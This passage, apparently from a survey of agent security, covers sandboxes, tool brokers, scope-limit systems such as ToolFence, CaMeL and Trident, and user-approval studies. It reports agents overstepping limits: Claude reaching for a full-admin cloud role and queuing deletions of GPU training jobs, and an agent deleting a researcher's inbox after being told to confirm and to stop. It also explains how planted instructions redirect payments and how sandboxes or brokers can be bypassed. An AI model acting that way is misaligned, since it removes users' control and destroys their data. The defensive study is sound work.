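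Codex used to have another policy, `untrusted`, under which it asked before running any command outside a trusted set. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, says version 0.149.0 removed it in August 2026. The remaining policies are `on-request`, `never` and a granular one, which lets the user keep some kinds of prompts and reject the rest automatically.

The sandbox removes most of the approval requests that a user would otherwise have to answer. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed approval, which Codex can request from the user or from a reviewer model.

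Rules that allow interpreters can undo much of this. In Codex, a prefix rule applies to commands outside the sandbox, so a rule that allows `python` lets any Python program run there without user confirmation. Similarly, when a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model may retry it outside, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A rule saved months before a user turns on the sandbox could therefore remove much of its protection.

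Both products let an administrator close part of the gap. A setting in Claude Code disables the unsandboxed retry. OpenAI restricts its own staff to the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, and staff can't override this restriction.

### One program that calls many tools

Some agents use code even when ordinary tool calls would work. Cloudflare's Code Mode presents MCP tools to the model as a TypeScript library, and the model writes a program that calls them. Anthropic has described a similar design, code execution with MCP, in which the model finds tools as code files and imports the ones it needs. In smolagents, a library from Hugging Face, the model can write each action as a short Python snippet.

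For the cleanup task, the model might write:

```python
for report in files.list("/shared/reports"):
    if report.modified < "2026-01-01":
        files.delete(report.path)
```

With ordinary tool calls, the list of 40 files would pass through the model before it proposed the deletions. Here the program handles the list, and the model might receive only a final count. This saves tokens and time, and it can keep private data out of the conversation. However, anyone who reads the conversation afterwards sees less of what happened.

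The host receives one proposal, to run this program, but the program may delete 31 files or none. Nobody can determine the number from the text, because it depends on the folder. A check before the program starts can decide whether the agent may run code at all. Per-call authorization has to happen later, each time the program calls a tool:

1. The host creates a small function for each tool and puts it in the sandbox. The function contains no credential.
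2. When the program calls `files.delete`, the function sends the tool name and the path to a broker, a program outside the sandbox.
3. The broker checks the call against its policy. If the policy allows it, the broker adds the credential and passes the call to the tool server.
4. The result returns to the program, which continues with the next file.

The broker receives a tool name and a separate path, as it would for an ordinary tool call, so a check like ScopeGate can work there without parsing Python. In this respect, generated code that reaches the outside world only through such functions is easier to control than a shell command.

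This arrangement works only if the program has to go through the broker. If the sandbox contains the storage key and can reach the storage service, the program can bypass the broker by sending its own request. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that agent-written code can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment provides. The credentials therefore have to stay with the broker, and the network rules have to block direct connections to the storage service.

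A denial also has different consequences inside a program. After an ordinary tool call, the refusal goes to the model, which can reconsider. Generated code may receive it as an error and carry on. Consider a program that copies each report to an archive and then deletes the original:

```python
for report in old_reports:
    try:
        files.copy(report.path, "/shared/archive")
    except PermissionError:
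        pass
    files.delete(report.path)
```

If the policy allows deletions in the reports folder but no writes to the archive, the broker refuses every copy and allows every deletion. Each decision follows the policy, but the reports are deleted without being archived. A safer host would stop the whole program at the first denial and return the error to the model. Stopping still can't undo earlier calls, so if the broker refused the twentieth deletion in a batch, 19 files would already be gone.

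Asking a person creates a similar problem. If the broker requested approval for each deletion, the user would have to answer 31 questions while the program waited. A single approval at the start would be quicker but would cover files that nobody had listed yet. One compromise is to run the selection first, show the user the 31 names, and have the broker accept deletions only for those paths.

### What a sandbox cannot judge

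Like any scope limit, a sandbox would stop the agent from deleting the contracts but not from deleting all 40 reports, which are in a permitted folder. OpenAI partly allows for such mistakes by having Codex recommend `read-only` mode for folders without version control, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. A shared folder of reports would often lack version control, so `read-only` mode would protect the reports but also prevent the agent from doing the job without approval.

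The sandbox's limits are more serious for remote systems. Suppose the team keeps its reports with a cloud storage company. To read them, the agent needs network access to the company's servers and a valid credential. If that credential also permits deletion, the agent can use it to delete every report. Read and delete requests go to the same host with the same credential, so from the sandbox both look like an encrypted connection to an approved address. The sandbox's file rules don't apply either, because the reports were never on the local disk.

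Anthropic's account of auto mode describes two such incidents inside the company. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. In the other, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The reviewer model blocked the actions in both cases. A sandbox that permitted connections to those systems would not have blocked them.

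## Scope limits: who sets them and from what

Preventing deletions like the ones Claude queued at Anthropic requires limits on the action itself, such as which training jobs the agent may end. The main disagreement about scope is whether a language model may help write these limits.

### Four ways to limit an action

Suppose the user of the cleanup agent adds a sentence: "Then email Dana, who owns the folder, a list of what you deleted." The task now needs one deletion and one email. A scope limit can restrict four things:

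| Limit on | Rule for this task | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can list, read and delete files, look up addresses and send email | Changing who can open the folder | Deleting `/shared/contracts` |
| Argument values | The folder must be `/shared/reports` and the recipient must be Dana | Deleting the contracts | Emailing Dana a salary file that the agent read earlier |
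| Data flows | The email can contain file names but no file contents | Emailing the salary file | Deleting more reports in a second call with a later date |
| Number of calls | One deletion and one email | The second deletion | One deletion with the wrong date |

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared limits on tool names alone with limits that also cover argument values. For each of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, they built calls that the task didn't need and tested whether a defense would allow them. They gave more weight to irreversible calls and calls that affect other people or money. A perfect list of tool names for each task still allowed 35.5 percent of the weighted total of these calls and admitted 99 of 609 planted attacks. A list of exact argument values allowed 0.2 percent and admitted one attack. No real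 operator has such a list, because the researchers built it from the benchmark's answers, but the difference shows how much risk remains when a limit covers only tool names.

Limits on number matter because calls that are harmless individually can add up to harm. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of several payments that each stay under a cap but exceed it together. The unit being limited also matters, because a budget of one `delete_files` call permits deleting 31 files or all 40.

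### Rules that people write in advance

ScopeGate's list of verified accounts is a simple case of a fixed rule. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a language for more detailed ones, which the application installs before the agent starts. A shortened contract for the cleanup task might look like this:

```text
contract tidy_reports {
  resolve owner: LookupOwner() -> email
  user: [
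    directory.lookup("reports-owner"),
    file.delete("/shared/reports") {
      args: [folder, modified_before],
      where: {modified_before: in("2026-01-01")}
    },
    message.send(@owner) { args: [recipient, body] }
  ]
  application: same
}
```

Each permission works once unless the contract sets another quota. `@owner` is an empty slot that only the `email` field from the named directory lookup can fill, so a new address for Dana in a report has no effect. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra disables the slot for the rest of the task. Every action must also be on the application's own list of permitted actions, which here is the same as the user's.

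Agenra's call checker is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proofs establish that no permission exceeds its quota, that a slot's value came from the designated lookup, and that a restricted argument came from the tool named in the contract. They assume that calls run one at a time and that the directory, the descriptions of what each tool does, and the Python code that carries calls to the checker can be trusted. Most importantly, the application has to turn the user's request into the right contract, because Agenra doesn't infer intent.

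The researchers' own test policy shows how easily a policy writer can miss something. The agent had to run a private report through a tool called `Sanitize`, which keeps only the public fields, and send the result to Alice. The original policy required only that the message be public, so the agent could have sent her any other public text. A new rule required the message to come from `Sanitize`. But the agent could still run an attacker's document through `Sanitize` and send that, so the policy needed another rule.

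Widening a permission later can also break a workflow. Suppose a policy allows one deletion of file B and one deletion of file A, listed in that order, and an administrator widens the permission for B to cover either file. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, though it can delete A again. Agenra includes a check for changes that break existing workflows. Of 51 test revisions, it certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that didn't. A revision that passes this check can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota to two preserves every workflow but also permits a second email.

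Agenra appears to reduce task completion only slightly, if at all, but the trials were small. Without attacks, two open-weight models completed all five deliveries both with and without Agenra. Under a fixed set of attacks, a Qwen model made 15 unauthorized sends in 20 runs without a guard and none with Agenra. It completed only 5 of the 20 tasks in either case, so the attacks caused that loss. A guard the researchers wrote by hand for the same task also stopped every unauthorized send.

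Writing a contract for every task takes a lot of work. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a model draft general rules instead, and people approve them before deployment:

1. The model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, records of ordinary tasks, and attacks that earlier drafts failed to stop.
2. Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical statements, looks for any situation in which the rules would break a listed safety property. After people review the rules, the developers freeze them.
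3. When the agent proposes a call, ActGov fills in a fixed set of facts about it, called records. Ordinary code supplies some of them, such as whether the task permits this tool. A model supplies others by choosing from fixed answers, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text.
4. Ordinary code applies the frozen rules to the records and allows or denies the call.

In the cleanup task, the record for the call to delete the contracts should show that the folder name came from an uploaded file, and a rule can then deny the call. If the model wrongly records that the user supplied the name, the rules may allow the deletion. Z3's result covers the rules but not the accuracy of the records.

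On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov, and the four models completed 4 to 14 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents have to follow some of the instructions they find, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's completion rate fell there from 76.7 to 60.0 percent, while Qwen3.6-Flash's stayed at 66.7 percent.

These results depend on rules developed for the same benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, DeepSeek completed only 10.0 percent of ordinary tasks. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4 percent, compared with 87.8 percent without a defense. No attack succeeded in either case, but few companies would keep an agent that could not complete most of its new tasks.

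### Rules that a model derives from the request

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, generate new limits for each request. Before the agent reads anything, a separate model call receives the user's request and a list of tool definitions that the host's operator has reviewed. It doesn't receive descriptions written by third parties, where an attacker could hide instructions. The model returns a plan of permissions, each with a tool, a kind of effect, a maximum number of uses, and a binding for every argument. The binding specifies where the value must come from:

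| Binding | Permitted source | Example in the cleanup task |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | An exact value in the user's request or in a trusted record on the host | The folder, if the host has a record that "the shared folder" means `/shared/reports` |
| Derived | A named field in the output of a named tool, during this session | Dana's address, from the directory lookup |
| Free | Anywhere | The wording of the email |

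Ordinary code then checks every call for a matching permission, compares each value with its binding, and confirms that the permission has at least one use left. The call to delete the contracts fails because the folder differs from the attested value.

ToolFence reserves a use before the tool runs. The agent gets the use back if the host can verify that nothing happened, but the use stays reserved if the outcome is unknown. Agenra counts every attempt as a use, including failures. That is simpler, but it could prevent an agent from retrying a deletion that never started.

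Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on Llama 3.3 70B by removing its parts one at a time and attacking it with a mixture of planted text and poisoned memory. Attacks succeeded in 5.1 percent of runs with every part in place and 24.0 percent without the argument bindings, so the bindings provide much of the protection.

The initial plan is based only on the request and often omits a step that the task turns out to need. ToolFence can then ask a reviewer model to grant another permission. Without these grants, the agent completed 35.8 percent of attacked tasks, down from 44.3 percent with them and below the 40.1 percent it completed with no defense. The initial plan alone therefore blocks a lot of legitimate work.

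With the grants, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max from 21.2 percent to zero, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. Attacks spread over many steps still succeeded in 29.4 percent of runs with the same model. Li and colleagues attribute some of these successful attacks to the reviewer, which can approve an overly broad permission when several planted records make a harmful step look necessary. The model that writes the initial plan never receives planted text, but the reviewer judges proposals from an agent that has read it.

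### Limits that follow the data

Provenance is a record of where a value came from. ToolFence and Agenra check it for particular arguments. CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, tracks it for every value an agent handles. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's three components. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan and checks each tool call against a policy.

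For the cleanup task, the privileged model might write this program before anything opens a report:

```python
for report in list_files("/shared/reports"):
    text = read_file(report.path)
    answer = ask_quarantined("Is this report out of date?", text)
    if answer == "yes":
        delete_file(report.path)
```

The planted sentence can't add a step that deletes the contracts, because the program is already written. But it can still influence the quarantined model. For example, someone could keep an uploaded file from being deleted by writing in it that it is current, or could edit a document that is open to outsiders so that it gets deleted.

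*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the interpreter limits this influence. The interpreter labels every value with the sources it came from and the people who may read it. A policy is a short Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, then returns "allow" or "deny". One policy could stop the agent from emailing Dana anything she isn't allowed to read. Another could refuse any deletion that depends on untrusted text. That would protect current reports from a false "yes", but it would also stop the program above from deleting anything, since every answer depends on a report's text.

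CaMeL relies on its interpreter, policies and source labels being correct. The interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as dynamic types and exceptions make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. The paper proposes using a smaller language designed for security instead.

Provenance also doesn't show how much of a quota has been used. When Shivakumar and colleagues used CaMeL's policy engine for their report delivery task, they had to add their own code for quotas, approvals and the link to Alice's address.

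In three separate studies, CaMeL stopped all or nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. Its cost in completed tasks is harder to pin down. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but later tests mostly found large losses:

| Test | Model | Ordinary tasks completed without a defense | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, AgentDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 73.2% |
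| Sharma and colleagues, AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| *Trident*, AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.8% | 20.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDyn | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to their own test setup, which may partly explain their low figures. CaMeL is also slow. In Li and colleagues' measurements, an average task took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, 10.3 with ToolFence and 6.3 with no defense.

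*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the loss in task completion to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *Trident*'s results suggest this is only partly right. Its benchmark, ReplanInject, consists mostly of tasks in which retrieved text determines part of the plan. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 377 runs, the quarantined model failed to extract the information, which a better model might fix. In another 574, the policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker but depended on untrusted data, and it would do the same with a better model.

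### May a model write the policy?

Mellafe Zuvic answers no, starting from the premise that a model may propose any call once it has read an attacker's text. Nobody in this debate seems to dispute that premise.

Letting this model set its own limits would be circular, because the text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the limits. Tests of Progent, a defense in which a model revises the rules as tool results arrive, support this. *Trident* reports that when the testers approved every revision, ReplanInject attacks succeeded against Progent in 7.0 to 41.8 percent of runs, depending on the model.

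But ScopeGate's ban covers all model output, even in rules prepared in advance. The circularity argument doesn't justify a ban that broad, because a model that has never read the attacker's text can't pass it on. Taken literally, the ban would also exclude ActGov's rules, which a model drafted, even if an administrator had checked every line.

The case for deriving rules from each request starts from the premise that fixed rules can't reflect what a user asked for today. The evidence for this is good. An operator whose agents tidy folders for every team has to permit deletions in all of those folders, so an agent working for one team could delete another team's reports. Fixed rules can be narrower, but ActGov's results on unfamiliar tasks show that narrow rules can cause problems when the work changes.

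The remaining premise is that retrieved text can't inject instructions into a model that receives only the user's words. *Trident*, whose policy-writing model works this way, includes a machine-checked proof that if the model's random choices stay the same, nothing an attacker puts in the data can change the rules the model writes.

However, this depends heavily on the word "only". ToolFence's reviewer doesn't meet that condition, and users sometimes include an attacker's words in their own requests. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, five of 285 unauthorized calls got through. All five came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. Because the number was in the request, checking its source couldn't help. A fixed list of verified accounts would have stopped the payment.

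A model that is safe from injection can also get the rules wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested AC4A, in which a model writes permissions once from the request and the tool definitions. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the permissions, AC4A allowed every necessary call in only 47 of 92 tasks, and completion fell from 85.6 to 50.5 percent. It still allowed 11.1 percent of the weighted unnecessary calls. When the researchers repeated the test with identical input, about 7 to 9 percent of decisions changed, so two users who make the same request could get different limits.

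### A vague request

The request "Clear out the old reports in the shared folder" is difficult for both approaches. A fixed rule can limit deletions to `/shared/reports`, but it doesn't define what this user means by "old". An operator could supply a company-wide definition, such as reports past their required retention period. That might be better than the agent's guess, but it would block a user who wanted to delete last month's drafts.

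A model that reads only the request also has to guess. If it chose 1 January 2026 again and the user meant only the 12 replaced reports, 19 of the 31 permitted deletions would be unwanted. But guessing early does prevent a planted sentence from later moving the date forward to cover all 40 files.

ToolFence's bindings would at least expose the problem. The date determines which files are removed, so the plan shouldn't leave it free. But the date isn't in the request, so it can't be attested unless the host has a trusted record of it. A strict system would refuse the call until someone supplied a date, while a more lenient one would treat the model's guess as the user's instruction.

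### A target that appears only in a document

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change the standing order for rent, transaction 7, from 1,100 to 1,200. The benchmark can also plant an instruction in the notice to redirect transaction 6, the user's Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account, which would use the same tool as the rent change.

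Neither an operator nor a model that sees only the request can determine the figure of 1,200. Sharma and colleagues tested how several defenses treated the correct update and three updates with wrong amounts, including zero. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, Progent and AC4A allowed all four updates, which leaves the amount unprotected. CaMeL refused all four, which makes the task impossible.

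A ToolFence plan could require the amount to come from the notice, but this gives little protection when the attacker can write in the notice. A better approach is to restrict each argument according to who can supply it. *Trident* does this for a similar task, in which an agent pays a caterer's emailed invoice. The account must come from the company's record of approved vendors, so a false account number in the email has no effect. No trusted record contains the amount, so the policy accepts the figure in the email up to a cap.

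For the rent, a comparable rule could permit one change to the amount of transaction 7, forbid changing the recipient, and cap the increase at 20 percent. An attacker who controlled the notice could then raise the payment to 1,320, but the money would still go to the landlord. The user might lose 120 a month until somebody noticed, which is much better than an unlimited payment to a stranger.

A request such as "Do what Jane's email says" gives no basis for separating Jane's instructions from an attacker's additions, and *Trident* concludes that no policy can always separate them.

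### Letting the model narrow but not widen

The two approaches can work together if the model's rules can only remove permissions. In *Trident*, an administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task. A model that sees the request but no untrusted data then writes a narrower ceiling for this task and a policy for its first steps. Before the task starts, ordinary code checks that

*A*(*P*<sub>task</sub>) ⊆ *A*(*P*<sub>ceiling</sub>) ⊆ *A*(*P*<sub>root</sub>),

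where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits. The symbol ⊆ means that every call in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. A similar check covers sequences of calls, so the task policy can't permit two payments where the ceiling permits one.

In the cleanup task, the root policy might permit deletions in any team's reports folder but never in `/shared/contracts`. The model could narrow this to `/shared/reports` for today's request. If it misread the request, it might block a legitimate deletion or allow deletions in too many folders, but it couldn't allow them in `/shared/contracts`. This largely answers the circularity objection, since a mistaken or manipulated ceiling is never more permissive than the administrator's rules alone. The protection would weaken if administrators wrote looser root policies because they expected the model to narrow them.

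When the testers granted every approval request, *Trident* completed 54 to 74 percent of attacked tasks on ReplanInject, depending on the model, and at most 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded. Completion was only 22 to 41 percent on the 18 tasks in which retrieved text decides which actions to take.

A further test replaced the handwritten root policies with generic ones that allowed every read and required either the task policy or an approval for every write. With GPT-4.1, completion under attack fell only from 54.2 to 52.5 percent, and attack success rose from 4.1 to 5.8 percent. On this benchmark, the handwritten rules added little to the limits the model derived from each request. They matter more when a person makes a mistake. *Trident* asks the user about a call that exceeds the task's limits but stays within the root policy, and refuses any call that breaks the root policy without asking.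 A tired user could therefore approve deleting the wrong reports, but could not approve deleting the contracts.

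## Intent confirmation by the user

Asking a person before the agent acts is one of the most common safeguards in commercial agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production systems ask users to approve individual actions. An approval helps only if the user has made a real decision about the action that then runs, and there is good evidence that many approvals don't meet this condition.

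### What makes a confirmation valid

A valid confirmation has four conditions: the user sees the real action, understands its effect, can refuse it, and approves exactly what then runs.

The host has to build the confirmation question from the tool call itself to show the user the real action. If the model writes the question, it might describe a permanent deletion as "tidy up the reports folder", and the user would be approving that description rather than the deletion. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that some applications show only a tool name or a summary, without the arguments. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose a gateway in which trusted code generates the approval card from the call. The model can add an explanation, but the card labels it as untrusted.

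An accurate card can still be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative approval prompts. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, without the script's contents.

The host has to enforce user confirmation, because a model can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The host should therefore hold the call until the user answers through a channel the agent can't write to. If the agent can post in the chat where the user types "yes", it can approve its own call.

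A user's refusal can also be too narrow. If a user rejects an `rm` command, the model may next propose the same deletion in Python. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out the whole approach.

### Binding an approval to one call

As with a tool server's questions, the call can change after the user approves it. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European payment rules already address this problem by linking a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either voids the code.

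Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to every argument of a tool call by using a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If anything in the call changes, so does its digest. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def digest(call):
    text = json.dumps(call, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

# When the user approves
approved = digest(call_shown_to_user)

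# Just before the tool runs
if digest(call_to_run) != approved:
    raise PermissionError("The call changed after approval")
```

Sorting the fields gives the same call the same digest even if another program has reordered them. In the cleanup task, changing the date by one day would void the approval. Dong and colleagues describe user confirmation as one option in a monitor that normally just blocks calls, and they haven't tested it on people.

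The digest alone doesn't prevent the host from running the approved call twice. In the design by Shivakumar and colleagues, each approval is valid for one use, and the monitor marks it as used before the tool runs. Kodathala and colleagues also give each approval an expiry time.

A shell command's effect also depends on the environment it runs in. According to OSV, the agent software OpenClaw now ties an approval to the command's arguments, the working folder, the session and a hash of the environment variables (settings the command inherits).

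Even then, the command may read files that the approval doesn't cover. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined the history of 20 public code repositories, each with a file that somebody might approve before a run, such as a deployment workflow. In 542 commits, developers changed something the run reads. In 296 of those, the approved file stayed the same, so a check of its digest would have passed.

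Hossen proposes binding the approval to every repository file that the run is configured to read. A standing approval would then need renewing at about one commit in ten, which seems tolerable for a deployment. The difficulty is listing the files. Coding agents listed every file in 59 of 62 runs, but in two of the other three, the approval record covered a cloud deployment and listed none of the files that define it. So the software that checks the approval should get the list from the deployment tool or a declared manifest.

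The cleanup task has the same gap, which the host could close by binding the approval to the names and versions of the 31 selected files.

### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with 93 percent in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approve requests at almost the same rate. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that, in the company's one-week sample of command-line sessions, Kiro asked before 15.8 percent of tool calls and users approved 97.1 percent of those requests. That is about 158 requests and five refusals per 1,000 tool calls.

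Many people avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them bypassed, and 13.4 percent of the Kiro sessions started with a setting that trusts every tool.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

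Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code weren't much more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code later wouldn't necessarily reveal a harmful action, since a command can delete a folder or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

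Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey shows only an association, so it doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless.

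The answers are self-reported, and respondents weren't asked which actions they had already allowed through standing rules. Wu and colleagues also note that quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be reasonable.

Salerno and colleagues found signs of this kind of selective attention. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is accurate, people should catch an obviously dangerous command more often than their overall approval rate suggests.

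### The experiment with planted commands

To test whether people would approve a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval never ran anything dangerous.

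Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer model. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have caught only 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, because the testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed.

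The testers' catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. The decline is consistent with people tiring of prompts, but each tester received only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster and reading less from the start.

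With more than a thousand testers, chance can't explain the low overall rate, but it is less clear how well the rate carries over to ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing they did in a test environment could cause real damage. A developer with a production database open has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual, and these commands were clearly dangerous. A subtler mistake, such as the wrong date in a deletion, would presumably be harder to notice.

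Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when announcing that auto mode would become the default for many users. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Auto mode didn't achieve its score that way, since it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent in Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff. But Anthropic concedes in the same article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

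Evidence from real use is weaker but points in the same direction. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

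People can do much better in other conditions. In Yan's study, 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6 percent of these. They had few prompts to answer, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A developer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one.

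The participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88.2 percent of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 20.6 percent of the time. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since a person may welcome a $12 travel insurance policy they never asked for, but approving a clearly dangerous command is harder to defend.

### Inattention or safe requests

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If a careful user would refuse 1 percent of an agent's requests, their approval rate would be 99 percent, close to the 100 percent of someone who never reads the prompts. A rate of 97 percent could come from careful or careless users, depending on which requests they refuse.

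Some evidence suggests that most requests are safe. When Amazon used Kiro's new automatic reviewer internally, the reviewer handled roughly 97 percent of actions without asking the user, sent about 2 percent to the user, and blocked fewer than 1 percent. The share it found doubtful or unsafe is close to the 2.9 percent that Kiro users refused themselves, although the people and actions differed between the two samples.

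The planted commands matter more than the approval rate because they test whether people refuse the requests they should. In Anthropic's experiment, people mostly didn't. The most likely explanation for the 97 percent approval rate is therefore that most requests are safe, so people learn to stop reading them and miss the rare unsafe one.

### Fewer prompts

If harmless prompts lead users to stop reading, one remedy is to prompt them less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond a certain number, extra prompts use up the attention users will need to review a dangerous action. Running the agent in a sandbox and letting read-only actions proceed without approval can each eliminate many prompts.

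It matters how the host reduces the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to users who had approved everything in advance. These users saw no prompts, so confirmation gave them no protection.

In Yan's study, another 35 participants set standing rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested activity that these participants blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among those who answered every prompt.

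The rules themselves didn't allow most of those actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent in the group without rules. Yan can't explain the difference. Having written a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the two groups also didn't answer exactly the same prompts. Whatever the cause, showing users fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they will answer them better.

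### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people engage more when the question is about their goal. It is an imperfect measure of attention, though, because rejecting a plan is often part of working out what to do, as when a developer may prefer another design.

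The survey by Wu and colleagues supports this. Developers' most common reason for interrupting an agent, selected by 65 percent, was that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34 percent had interrupted an agent because of a risky or destructive command, and 57 percent wanted agents to pause when the instructions were ambiguous.

For the cleanup task, a useful plan might read: "Treat reports last modified before 1 January 2026 as old, and permanently delete all 31 of them." A user who wanted to archive the reports could correct this misunderstanding immediately, but might miss it in a prompt that shows `delete_files` with a folder and a date, because both values look sensible.

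But approving a plan doesn't control what the agent does next, because the plan is only text. The agent could still open the uploaded file and propose deleting the contracts. To make the approval binding, the host would have to turn the plan into limits on later calls, much as *Trident* checks each call against a policy for the task. Calls within those limits could then run without further confirmation from the user.

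### Grants with limits

Many prompts offer a choice between allowing an action once and always allowing it. Allowing it once leads to more prompts, while always allowing it can permit far more than the user intended. Wang and colleagues call this "scope creep", because each "always allow" widens what the agent can do and nothing later narrows it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and also found large gaps in user control.

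A limited grant falls between the two. Kodathala and colleagues describe grants that fix every argument except those that the user explicitly frees within a bound. Each grant also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. For the cleanup agent, one might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "delete_files",
  "folder": "/shared/reports",
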